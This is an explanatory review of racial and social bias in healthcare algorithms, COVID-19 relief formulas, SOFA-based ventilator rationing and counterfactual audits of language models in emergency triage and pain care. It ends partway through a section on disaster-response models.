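Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The pattern of spending fits this explanation, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

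To see how such a difference affects selection, suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year in group A but only $2,000 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. Also suppose that a model predicts next year's costs perfectly, and a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Admitted? | Cost in group B | Admitted? |
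|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | No | $6,000 | No |
| 4 | $12,000 | Yes | $8,000 | No |
| 5 | $15,000 | Yes | $10,000 | No |
| 6 | $18,000 | Yes | $12,000 | Yes |

Someone in group A needs four conditions to qualify, while someone in group B needs six, even though all the records and predictions are correct. In general, if a condition costs *a* dollars in group A and *b* dollars in group B, people with the same score *s* have *s/a* and *s/b* conditions. Members of group B are therefore *a/b* times as ill at any given score, or 1.5 times here, and more data or a better algorithm would not change that. In the real data, the ratio at the 97th percentile was about 1.26.

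A less accurate cost model could be fairer. If it used only the number of conditions each person had, it would predict the same cost for equally ill people in both groups, overestimate group B's costs, and admit people from both groups at the same level of illness. The commercial algorithm's inputs excluded patients' race but included their past costs, which presumably reflected their unequal access to care.

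Cost was chosen as the label because insurers already hold complete data on it, whereas health has no single measure. Looking for expensive patients also seemed sensible because the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was standard practice, too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

To test these reasons, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The figures describe the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

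| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These results undermine the argument about saving money. Care-management programmes mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. A programme meant to save money should therefore target avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the model trained on total cost, and it selected 50% more Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. The argument from convenience is stronger, since a developer who predicts health must first decide how to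 measure it. Counting conditions is also imperfect, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used stored data, and the researchers hoped the manufacturer would include the improvement in a later version.

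Changing the label would have raised the share of Black patients enrolled far more than the doctors' review of the scores did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, and 29.2% if it had selected the patients with the worst predicted health.

Developers may be able to compare labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity and tests it on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The paper reports that AEquity could identify the least biased label from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

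### Hospital relief based on past revenue

The same problem can arise without any machine learning. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which provided emergency money for hospitals and other health care providers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decided how to divide it. Avalere Health's *COVID-19 Relief Funding for Healthcare Providers* explains how HHS handled the first $50 billion. It paid out $30 billion in proportion to what each provider had received from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, in 2019. It then distributed $20 billion so that each provider's share of the whole $50 billion would match its share of patient revenue in 2018. For nearly every hospital, according to Buxbaum (2025), in *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*, the result was

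basic relief = 2% × past net revenue.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients with the same illnesses. One earns $40,000 per patient, while the other earns $30,000 because its patients get fewer procedures or have insurance that pays less. If funding is set at 2% of revenue, the first hospital receives $8 million and the second $6 million, even if the second has more COVID-19 patients.

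Revenue differs by race for much the same reason as cost does. NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* explains that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, so hospitals earn less from treating them. In *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits*, Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein (2022) found lower revenues at the tenth of hospitals with the largest share of Black patients than at all others. Schpero and Chatterjee (2022), in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, raise the same concern outside the pandemic about a $24 billion annual subsidy for hospitals with many low-income patients, which depends partly on how much care those patients use.

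Pragya Kakani, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and Amitabh Chandra measured the effect of the relief formula in 2020. KVIA's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests* reports that they compared 3,124 counties, where relief averaged $411 per resident. Counties with disproportionately large Black populations received $126 more per resident than others. But among counties with equal funding, the disproportionately Black ones had a heavier burden of COVID-19. According to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, separate grants to hard-hit areas partly explain why these counties received more, but the counties still received less than their case numbers, residents' health and hospital finances warranted. Kakani's team mostly estimated payments from the formula instead of using HHS payment records.

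*Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (Buxbaum and Rak, 2021) examined payments to 2,709 hospitals. Hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents got meaningfully more than others, but those in communities with a very high share of Hispanic residents did not. This is compatible with Kakani's finding, because a hospital can receive more than average and still too little for its needs. Fierce Healthcare reports that, without the grants for hospitals with many COVID-19 patients, hospitals treating a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others.

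Those grants depended on strict thresholds. Hospitals qualified if they had admitted at least 100 COVID-19 patients by 10 April 2020, or if they passed one of two later tests based on cases up to 10 June. HHS gave $21 billion to about 950 hospitals this way, and another $13 billion to about 900 hospitals with low profits and many poor patients.

HHS defended its use of revenue by telling reporters that it had distributed $62 billion in 40 days and that other approaches would have taken much longer. Speed is a good reason for the first payments, since a hospital running out of cash cannot wait for a better formula. The law also allowed relief for lost revenue, and past revenue is a reasonable guide to how much a hospital stands to lose. But speed is a weaker reason for the later payments. HHS collected case counts from hospitals for the period up to 10 April, so it soon had a direct measure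 of need that it could have used to allocate more of the money.

It is unclear whether a fairer formula would have improved care. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals that narrowly qualified for the extra grants or narrowly missed them. Those that qualified received about twice as much relief per bed, and their profit margins and liquidity improved, but their spending and services did not detectably change. Staff and equipment were sometimes unavailable at any price. Hospitals much closer to bankruptcy might have used the money differently.

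### Ventilator rationing and the SOFA score

During the pandemic, US states and hospitals also drew up plans, called crisis standards of care, for deciding who would get a ventilator or an intensive care bed if there were too few. Most relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Staff give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems and add them up, so the total ranges from 0 to 24. Patients with low totals have the best predicted chance of survival and get the highest priority. The six parts are:

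- lungs, from the level of oxygen in the blood;
- circulation, from blood pressure;
- kidneys, from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood;
- liver, from bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver lets build up;
- clotting, from the number of platelets;
- brain, from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness.

An accurate creatinine reading can still mislead. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* that Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with the same kidney function. A Black patient may therefore get an extra kidney point without being sicker. Under Pennsylvania's plan, that point could raise the patient's score from 5 to 6 and remove them from the highest priority group. Pulse oximeter errors that make a patient look healthier would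 have the opposite effect, raising the patient's priority.

Miller and colleagues tested three states' plans on records from 2014 and 2015, covering 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 hospitals. Black patients accounted for 16,688 of the 111,885 stays. The median score was 4 for both Black and white patients, but Black patients with high priority were more likely to survive. Under Pennsylvania's plan, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients in the highest tier died. The team then raised the threshold for Black patients until eligible Black and white patients had equal death rates after adjusting for hospital. This took an increase of two points in all three plans. The team counted the Black patients who would have gained priority as wrongly deprioritised.

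| Plan | Scores with highest priority | Scores with lowest priority | Black patients' stays wrongly deprioritised in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 12 or more | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | 0–7 | 12 or more | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 15 or more | 1,086 (6.5%) |

The patients and their scores were the same in every row, but by this count, Pennsylvania's stricter threshold affected more than twice as many stays as Maryland's.

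The counts probably overstate the harm, though. A group's average death rate depends on how many low-risk patients it contains as well as on the risk of those near the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a similar objection to comparing error rates. Subtracting the tiers of one plan from those of another gives the death rates near Pennsylvania's threshold. The 2,601 stays had scores of 6 or 7, and 9.4% ended in death, compared with 11.1% for white patients with the same scores. So SOFA did overestimate these patients' risk. But white patients with a score of 8 died in 16.6% of stays, which suggests that a correction of less than one point would have been enough. Among patients with scores of 9 to 11, the range that includes Maryland's 1,086 stays, Black patients died slightly more often than white patients (26.2% against 23.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. These are raw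 rates, and adjusting for hospital widened the racial gap in the highest tier.

In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from data on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure, 27,644 of them Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, it wrongly excluded 9.4% of all Black patients from the highest priority. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the racial error. In Miller's study, too, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same number of kidney points, but the platelet component erred in the opposite direction. The overall disparity remained after the team adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

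Other severity scores have the same problem as SOFA. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. The study included 166,751 patients, according to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*.

Evidence from COVID-19 patients is less complete. At five Yale New Haven hospitals, *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more, while Hispanic patients were not. In another health system, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients but no significant difference in deaths, as one would expect if SOFA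 exaggerates Black patients' risk.

*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* looked at 1,127 patients in two hospitals and found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority. Miller and colleagues object that it did not compare survival within each priority group, which matters because Black and white patients in their own data had almost identical scores but different death rates. Still, the two-hospital result is evidence against the simpler claim that rationing plans always give Black patients lower priority.

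Hospitals in Boston came close to using such a plan. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes how six hospitals scored intensive care patients in spring 2020 in case ventilators ran out. Among the 498 patients with complete scores, 15.2% of Black patients were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all others. But only 12 Black patients were in that group, and the difference between Black and white patients was not statistically significant. The hospitals added beds and ventilators and never rationed by score. In spring 2021, Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that no hospital had yet needed to use its rationing plan. The estimates above therefore describe what the plans would have done if used, not actual deaths.

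According to Penn Today, the designers wanted to save the most lives and to do so fairly. Doctors already knew SOFA, researchers had validated it in many populations, and a score based mostly on laboratory results leaves less room for prejudice at the bedside. But SOFA is not very good at predicting who will die. In Ashana's study, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for LAPS2, another score based on laboratory results. LAPS2 was also better calibrated, but it too overestimated deaths among Black patients, so using it would not have removed the disparity.

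Some plans also aimed to save as many years of life as possible. Massachusetts at first gave patients with serious long-term illnesses extra points, which lowered their priority. Advocates objected that these illnesses are more common among minorities and disabled people, and within two weeks the state told hospitals to use a doctor's estimate of life expectancy instead. That change avoided penalising every serious illness but gave more weight to individual judgement. Riviello and colleagues point out that ranking patients by expected years of life could deepen inequality even if the estimates were perfectly accurate, because people whose health has suffered from discrimination would also be last in line for a ventilator.

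### Should race be an input?

Raising the SOFA threshold only for Black patients would mean using race to decide who gets a ventilator. Miller's team made this adjustment to estimate the size of the disparity, and recommended developing a modified score or an alternative to SOFA. There is a wider dispute over whether medical algorithms should use race at all.

Supporters of including race can argue that a model without it may be unable to correct for a test that gives misleading results in one group, as pulse oximeters do. Leaving race out also does not guarantee fairness, as the care-management algorithm showed. Kusner and Loftus (2020) criticise this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness".

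Opponents reply that race is a social category and a poor substitute for the biological facts that doctors need. A correction based on a group average will be wrong for many of the group's members. It can also cause two patients with identical test results to receive different treatment because of their race, which the law sometimes prohibits. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* collects the views of health care organisations, and one respondent criticises the use of a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" as a proxy.

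The same correction for race can help Black patients in one setting and harm them in another. For years, laboratories used equations that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients to allow for their higher average creatinine. Such an adjustment makes these patients look healthier, which would raise their priority for a ventilator but delays a kidney transplant. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race, and the US transplant network later required race-neutral estimates for its waiting list.

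Even when the recorded outcomes are accurate, the effect of including race depends on what the model is trained to predict (the label). In the invented care-management programme, a model trained to predict cost could use data on group membership to lower group B's scores, which would make its cost predictions more accurate. Designers therefore need to choose the right label before they can judge whether including race will help.

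Kidney medicine has largely settled whether its own equations should use race, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs has removed race from its suicide-risk model, but there is no general rule. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a professional organisation that called for more information on which clinical algorithms use race. Some proposals for rationing ventilators avoid using an individual's race. Besides dropping creatinine from SOFA, hospitals could reserve some beds for patients from disadvantaged postcodes, or use an index of neighbourhood disadvantage to break ties, as US guidance on COVID-19 vaccines did. A postcode can be a proxy for race, but these rules would also cover white patients from poor areas and leave out Black patients from wealthy ones.

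## Do language models judge emergency patients differently by race or social status?

A large language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in words. Because it can read a triage nurse's notes directly, deleting the race column from the data is not enough to keep race out of its input. The notes may mention that a patient is Black, homeless or in need of an interpreter, or give a name that suggests an ethnic group. Hospitals are interested in these models partly because they can run some of them, called open models, on their own computers, which keeps patients' records private.

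Researchers have tested dozens of language models on written emergency cases. Some studies report large differences by race or social status, while others find almost none.

### How a counterfactual audit works

Nearly all of these tests are counterfactual audits. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) includes a case of a 38-year-old with pain in the left side that began suddenly three hours ago. The patient has vomited twice, is pacing the room and has blood in the urine, which suggests a kidney stone.

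The auditors write eight versions of this case, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Only one line changes, describing the patient as a White man, for example, or a Black woman. In a second set, that line gives only a name and an age, such as Todd Walsh or Lakisha Washington, 38. For every version, the auditors give the model the same instructions to act as an emergency physician, rate the patient's true pain from 0 to 10, and choose between no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong opioid.

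Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditors run each version through the model several times. Most models accept a number called a seed, which controls the random choices. The auditors compare the model's answer for the Black woman with its answer for the White man under the same seed, then repeat this with other cases.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed, in either direction. The average difference shows whether one group received higher ratings or more treatment overall. If a model denies a strong opioid to ten Black patients who would have received it as White patients, and gives it to ten other Black patients who would not have received it as White patients, the flip rate may be high but the average difference is zero.

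The wording of a case can prevent an audit from detecting bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models they tested repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. They removed the rating because copied answers could not show bias in the models' judgement.

### Audits that found differences

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest of these audits. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that they gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. Thirty-one versions of each case labeled the patient, for example by race, income level or sexual orientation, and one had no label.

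According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models recommended urgent treatment, invasive procedures and psychiatric assessment far more often for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the patient's condition did not call for these measures. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as needed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives the same figure. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

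The result for Black patients is the opposite of the undertreatment researchers have documented among human clinicians. But extra care can also harm patients, because invasive procedures carry risks and a needless psychiatric evaluation may distract staff from a physical illness. The income result is easier to interpret, because a patient who doesn't get a necessary scan may have a serious condition that goes undetected.

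In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked at combinations of sex and race. They took the records of 205 real emergency patients, dropped those with too little information and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models rated the resulting 2,280 cases on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a US triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

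Average ratings differed significantly by race in five of the seven models, even after correction for multiple tests. The widest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men 3.05, a difference of two-thirds of a triage level. In Llama 3.1 70B the largest gap was only 0.06 of a level, so a statistically significant difference may have little practical importance. The effect of sex also depended on race. Claude 3 Sonnet rated Hispanic women 0.38 of a level more urgent than Hispanic men, but White women only 0.10 more urgent than White men.

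Lee and colleagues describe White men as the least favoured group in every model, but their averages show this for only three of the seven, including one tie. Still, most of the large gaps favoured minority patients. When the team told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank to 0.23 of a level. An earlier version of the work, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that language models may already be less biased than human staff, but it did not measure bias in nurses or doctors.

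### What changes a child's triage level

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 records of children in emergency care. Each model first assigned an ESI level from the clinical record alone, then rated the same record with one added phrase, such as a statement that the child had no medical insurance. The researchers instructed the models to ignore race, language, insurance and housing. They also turned off random word choice and excluded one model that still gave inconsistent answers.

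Adding a phrase changed the level in 16.02% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, and in 5.27% for a version that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on triage cases. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more consistent. The rate was 40.75% for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general-purpose model, and 41.18% for MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical one.

These rates do not measure racial bias, because they cover phrases that might properly affect urgency, such as advance warning from an ambulance crew, and count changes in both directions. Even an uninformative phrase can alter an answer. Describing the child as White changed 15.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, and describing the child as Black changed 19.0%. Comparing opposite phrases with each other is therefore more useful than comparing either with the original record.

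| Phrase added to the record | Base model: less urgent | Base model: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
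| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 1.7% | 14.2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

In the base model, the balance between upward and downward changes in urgency was almost the same for Black and White children. Housing and language had much larger effects, with the model tending to treat homeless children and those who needed an interpreter as more urgent. A record of substance use more often lowered a child's priority. Omar's team also found more urgent recommendations for homeless patients.

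The fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case when the added phrase said that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. But it had learned from urgency levels that nurses assigned, and Aljohani and colleagues cite evidence that such levels differ by race, language and insurance. This audit would not detect any bias the model had absorbed from the way nurses describe certain patients' symptoms, because the description of the symptoms stayed the same.

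### Audits that found little or no difference by race

Young and Matthews reached a different conclusion about pain care. Their first study tested four open models on six cases. Their second tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set that a clinical expert wrote to test for bias.

The second study made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and a patient of another identity. In 25 of them the difference was significant on its own, but at the usual threshold one test in twenty will be significant by chance even if there is no real difference. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Under a weaker correction, applied within each model separately, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or were offered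 an opioid more often.

A lack of significant differences does not prove equal treatment, so Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference they could rule out. In pain ratings for the 50 Q-Pain cases, no average difference exceeded 0.17 points on the ten-point scale, and they could rule out differences larger than about a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the widest uncertainty range allowed for a gap of about 16 points in how often an opioid was offered. A gap of that size would mean that 16 in every 100 patients missed out on strong pain relief because of their identity. The expert also considered an opioid appropriate in all 50 cases, so these cases do not test whether race affects the decision when an opioid should be withheld.

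Earlier work on GPT-4 had similar results. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 short cases, which did not affect the model's performance, according to Lee and colleagues. Young and Matthews describe another study, by Cameron Young and colleagues, in which race and sex did not influence how GPT-4 and Google's Gemini rated pain or recommended opioids in 40 real cases.

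Race and social status may also have different effects. A 2026 audit of emergency triage by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, took patients' outcomes into account. According to Young and Matthews' summary, homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age and frequent emergency visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. This fits the small effect of race in Aljohani's base model, although language did affect that model's ratings.

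### When a model disagrees with itself

A model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the patient's identity. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model two identical descriptions of a patient with signs of heart damage. The model recommended intensive care the first time but not the second. If the second description had identified the patient as Black, an auditor might have mistaken this inconsistency for bias.

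The team ran 16 invented cases ten times each to measure how often a model gives different answers to the same case. Their main model's answers differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. This rate, which they call the instability floor, was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Sixteen cases are too few to rank the decisions precisely, and the instructions never defined "caution", which may account for some of the disagreement.

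An auditor should therefore compare the flip rate between identities with the floor. But a flip rate close to the floor does not show that a model is fair. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability *p* for a White patient and *q* for an otherwise identical Black patient. Two runs for the White patient disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs for the Black patient with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A run for one disagrees with a run for the other with probability

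*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose a model offers a strong opioid to a White patient in 50% of runs and to a Black patient in 40%. Two runs for the same patient will differ 49% of the time on average (the floor), and one run for each patient will differ 50% of the time (the flip rate). This serious disparity raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the floor. Auditors therefore need to test whether the changes favor one group, because random inconsistency should help and harm each group equally often.

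This objection weakens some audits more than others. Young and Matthews report that in an earlier audit of their own, changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage answers, depending on the model. We can't tell how much of that was due to gender without knowing how often the same models change their answers when the same cases are repeated. Their pain study did measure this. On the Q-Pain cases, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question, typically by half a percentage point. The study's conclusion also rests on average differences, so it avoids the problem with flip rates.

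Random inconsistency is a poor explanation for the other audits' main results. Omar's team reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly reply that individual answers can change often even when totals stay stable, but the main findings of Omar's team and of Lee and colleagues concern totals for whole groups. In Aljohani's audit, seven of the ten models, including both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical answers in five repeated runs.

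### Why the results differ

| Audit | What the models decided | Models tested | Differences by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai (Omar's team) | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health evaluation | Nine, including GPT-4o | More urgent and invasive care for Black patients |
| Lee and colleagues | Urgency | Seven, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and o3-mini | Significant in five models; the large gaps mostly favoured minorities |
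| Aljohani and colleagues | Urgency for children | Ten open models, including Qwen2.5, MedGemma and GPT-OSS | Small in both versions of Qwen2.5-7B |
| Young and Matthews | Pain rating and opioids | 17, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None after correction across the study |

Newer models may be less biased. Q-Pain found significant differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews did not find these differences in current models, and suggest that developers have since trained models to respond carefully when someone mentions race. Lee and colleagues think the same training may have overcorrected, which would explain why some models favour minority patients. Neither team tested its explanation.

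The age of the models cannot fully explain the differences, because two of the audits tested GPT-OSS-120B and got very different results. In Aljohani's audit, 32% of its triage ratings became more urgent and 21% less urgent when a demographic phrase was added to the record. In the pain study, its average ratings for different identities were never more than 0.17 points apart. Part of this contrast comes from the measures. Aljohani's audit counted every change from a record with no added phrase, while the pain study compared average ratings between identities, where opposite changes would cancel out.

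The task probably matters too. In the pain study, the clinical details of a Q-Pain case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, leaving little for the patient's identity to explain. Many real triage records contain only a brief complaint and a few vital signs. With so little clinical information, a model might rely more on an identity label, though nobody has tested this by shortening the same cases.

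The results could also depend on how auditors reveal a patient's identity. A model trained to be careful about race might avoid bias when the prompt says "a Black woman" but not when it gives only a name. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal this hidden bias, but the names did not. Of the 17 configurations they tested on Q-Pain, 15 rated Black patients' pain slightly higher on average than White patients' pain when the prompts used explicit labels, and 12 did when the prompts used names.

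Names can also mislead an auditor. One of the open models, Gemma 3, appeared to rate every minority patient's pain higher than a White man's. Almost all of the difference came from its unusually low ratings for Greg Baker, one of the two White male names. It rated the other, Todd Walsh, about the same as everyone else. If the auditors had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken a reaction to the name Greg Baker for racial bias.

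Correcting for multiple tests explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. It removed the 25 apparent differences in the pain study, but Lee and colleagues also made this correction and still found differences in most models. Study size also matters, since an audit with 1.7 million answers can detect very small effects.

Together, the audits give little reason to think that recent language models routinely rate Black patients as less urgent or in less pain, but more reason for concern about social status. Omar's team found that models recommended fewer tests for poorer patients, and Jarrett's found harmful changes linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use. Young and Matthews also cite work by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in which stigmatising language in clinicians' notes led models to recommend less aggressive treatment.

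### Tested models and real hospitals

None of these audits examined a system that a hospital was using to treat patients. Lee and colleagues call their work an early, pre-clinical evaluation, and Mount Sinai lists pilots in hospitals among its next steps. A working system would have its own instructions and longer records. Staff might also correct its mistakes, a possibility researchers have explored in an experiment with a crisis hotline.

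Most of the audited models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. The newest is Beam, an open model released in October 2026, which Young and Matthews added while they were collecting data. The commercial models in their study, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are much weaker than the best current ones. The results may therefore be poor evidence about the strongest systems, but they are more relevant to hospitals that run small open models on their own computers.

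Such a hospital would need to test its exact set-up. In the pain study, the share of answers that recommended a high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% in one model to 93% in another. Young and Matthews also ran two versions of Gemma 3, a compressed one on their own computer and a fuller one through an online service. The online version recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. The differences between racial groups did not change significantly between the two versions, but a patient's treatment would have depended heavily on which one the hospital used.

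## Do disaster and emergency-call systems overlook minority communities?

After a disaster, responders often have to find the people who need help before deciding whom to help first. They may use social media posts, phone records or aerial images, and a model built on such data can overlook communities that rarely appear in it.

There is less evidence of bias against minorities in disaster and emergency-call systems than in medicine. None of the studies below measured error rates by ethnic group for a system in actual use by responders.

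| System | Used in a real emergency? | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model of rescue requests in Hurricane Harvey | No, researchers built it afterwards | By neighbourhood, including a measure of minority status |
| Drone damage assessment after Hurricanes Debby and Helene | Yes | None |
| Cash offers after Hurricane Ian | Yes | None reported |
| Togo's pandemic payments | Yes | By ethnicity and religion, in a simulated national version |
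| Satellite poverty maps in ten countries | No, simulated aid programmes | Urban and rural areas only |
| Jordan's Takaful payments | Yes | Study of the rules, without error rates |
| Economic model of AI in emergency response | No, theory only | Bias assumed |

### People who do not post or call

A model that uses online posts or emergency calls to find people in need can count only those who ask for help. Suppose a flood strands 40 households in each of two neighbourhoods. In neighbourhood A, 20 households post a request online, but only 4 do in neighbourhood B, where fewer people have smartphones or speak the majority language. If rescuers send boats in proportion to requests, A gets five times as many boats as B.

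In *Roadmap Towards Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience Management*, Lee, Comes and colleagues (2022) warn that low-income people and racial minorities are underrepresented in location data and crowdsourced reports. Their paper sets out research priorities and does not measure how many people are missing from any particular system.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that 65% of people interviewed in a household survey in Togo in 2018 and 2019 owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men did, but only 33% of women. A model based on phone records there would have data on about twice as many rural men as women. People can share phones, but then the records may describe someone else's habits.

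### Rescue requests in Hurricane Harvey

When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, so many people rang 911 that calls could not get through. Many stranded residents asked for rescue on social media instead. In *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023) used these requests to test whether a model that predicts them would be biased against vulnerable neighbourhoods.

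They found 962 requests on Twitter with usable addresses and another 1,229 that volunteers had gathered from social media and online forms. Removing duplicates left 1,808 requests. They then calculated the number of requests per 1,000 households in each census block group, a small area used for official statistics.

The model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their predictions. The team began with 25 variables and kept the seven that were statistically significant. Five described the landscape, such as elevation and the share of roads in a flood zone. The other two were the share of homes occupied by renters and the share of households without a computer or similar device. The final model explained 19% of the variation in request rates.

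The team tested the model for bias on nine attributes. These were an official index of social vulnerability, the index's four parts, and four measures of digital access. For each attribute, they compared the least vulnerable or best-connected quarter of areas with the rest, using three criteria:

- Independence, like equal selection rates, requires similar predictions for both groups.
- Separation, like error rate balance, requires this only for areas with the same actual request rate.
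- Sufficiency, like calibration, requires similar actual request rates for areas with the same prediction.

For each criterion they estimated a ratio that equals 1 if the model is perfectly fair, with 1.25 as the threshold for unfairness.

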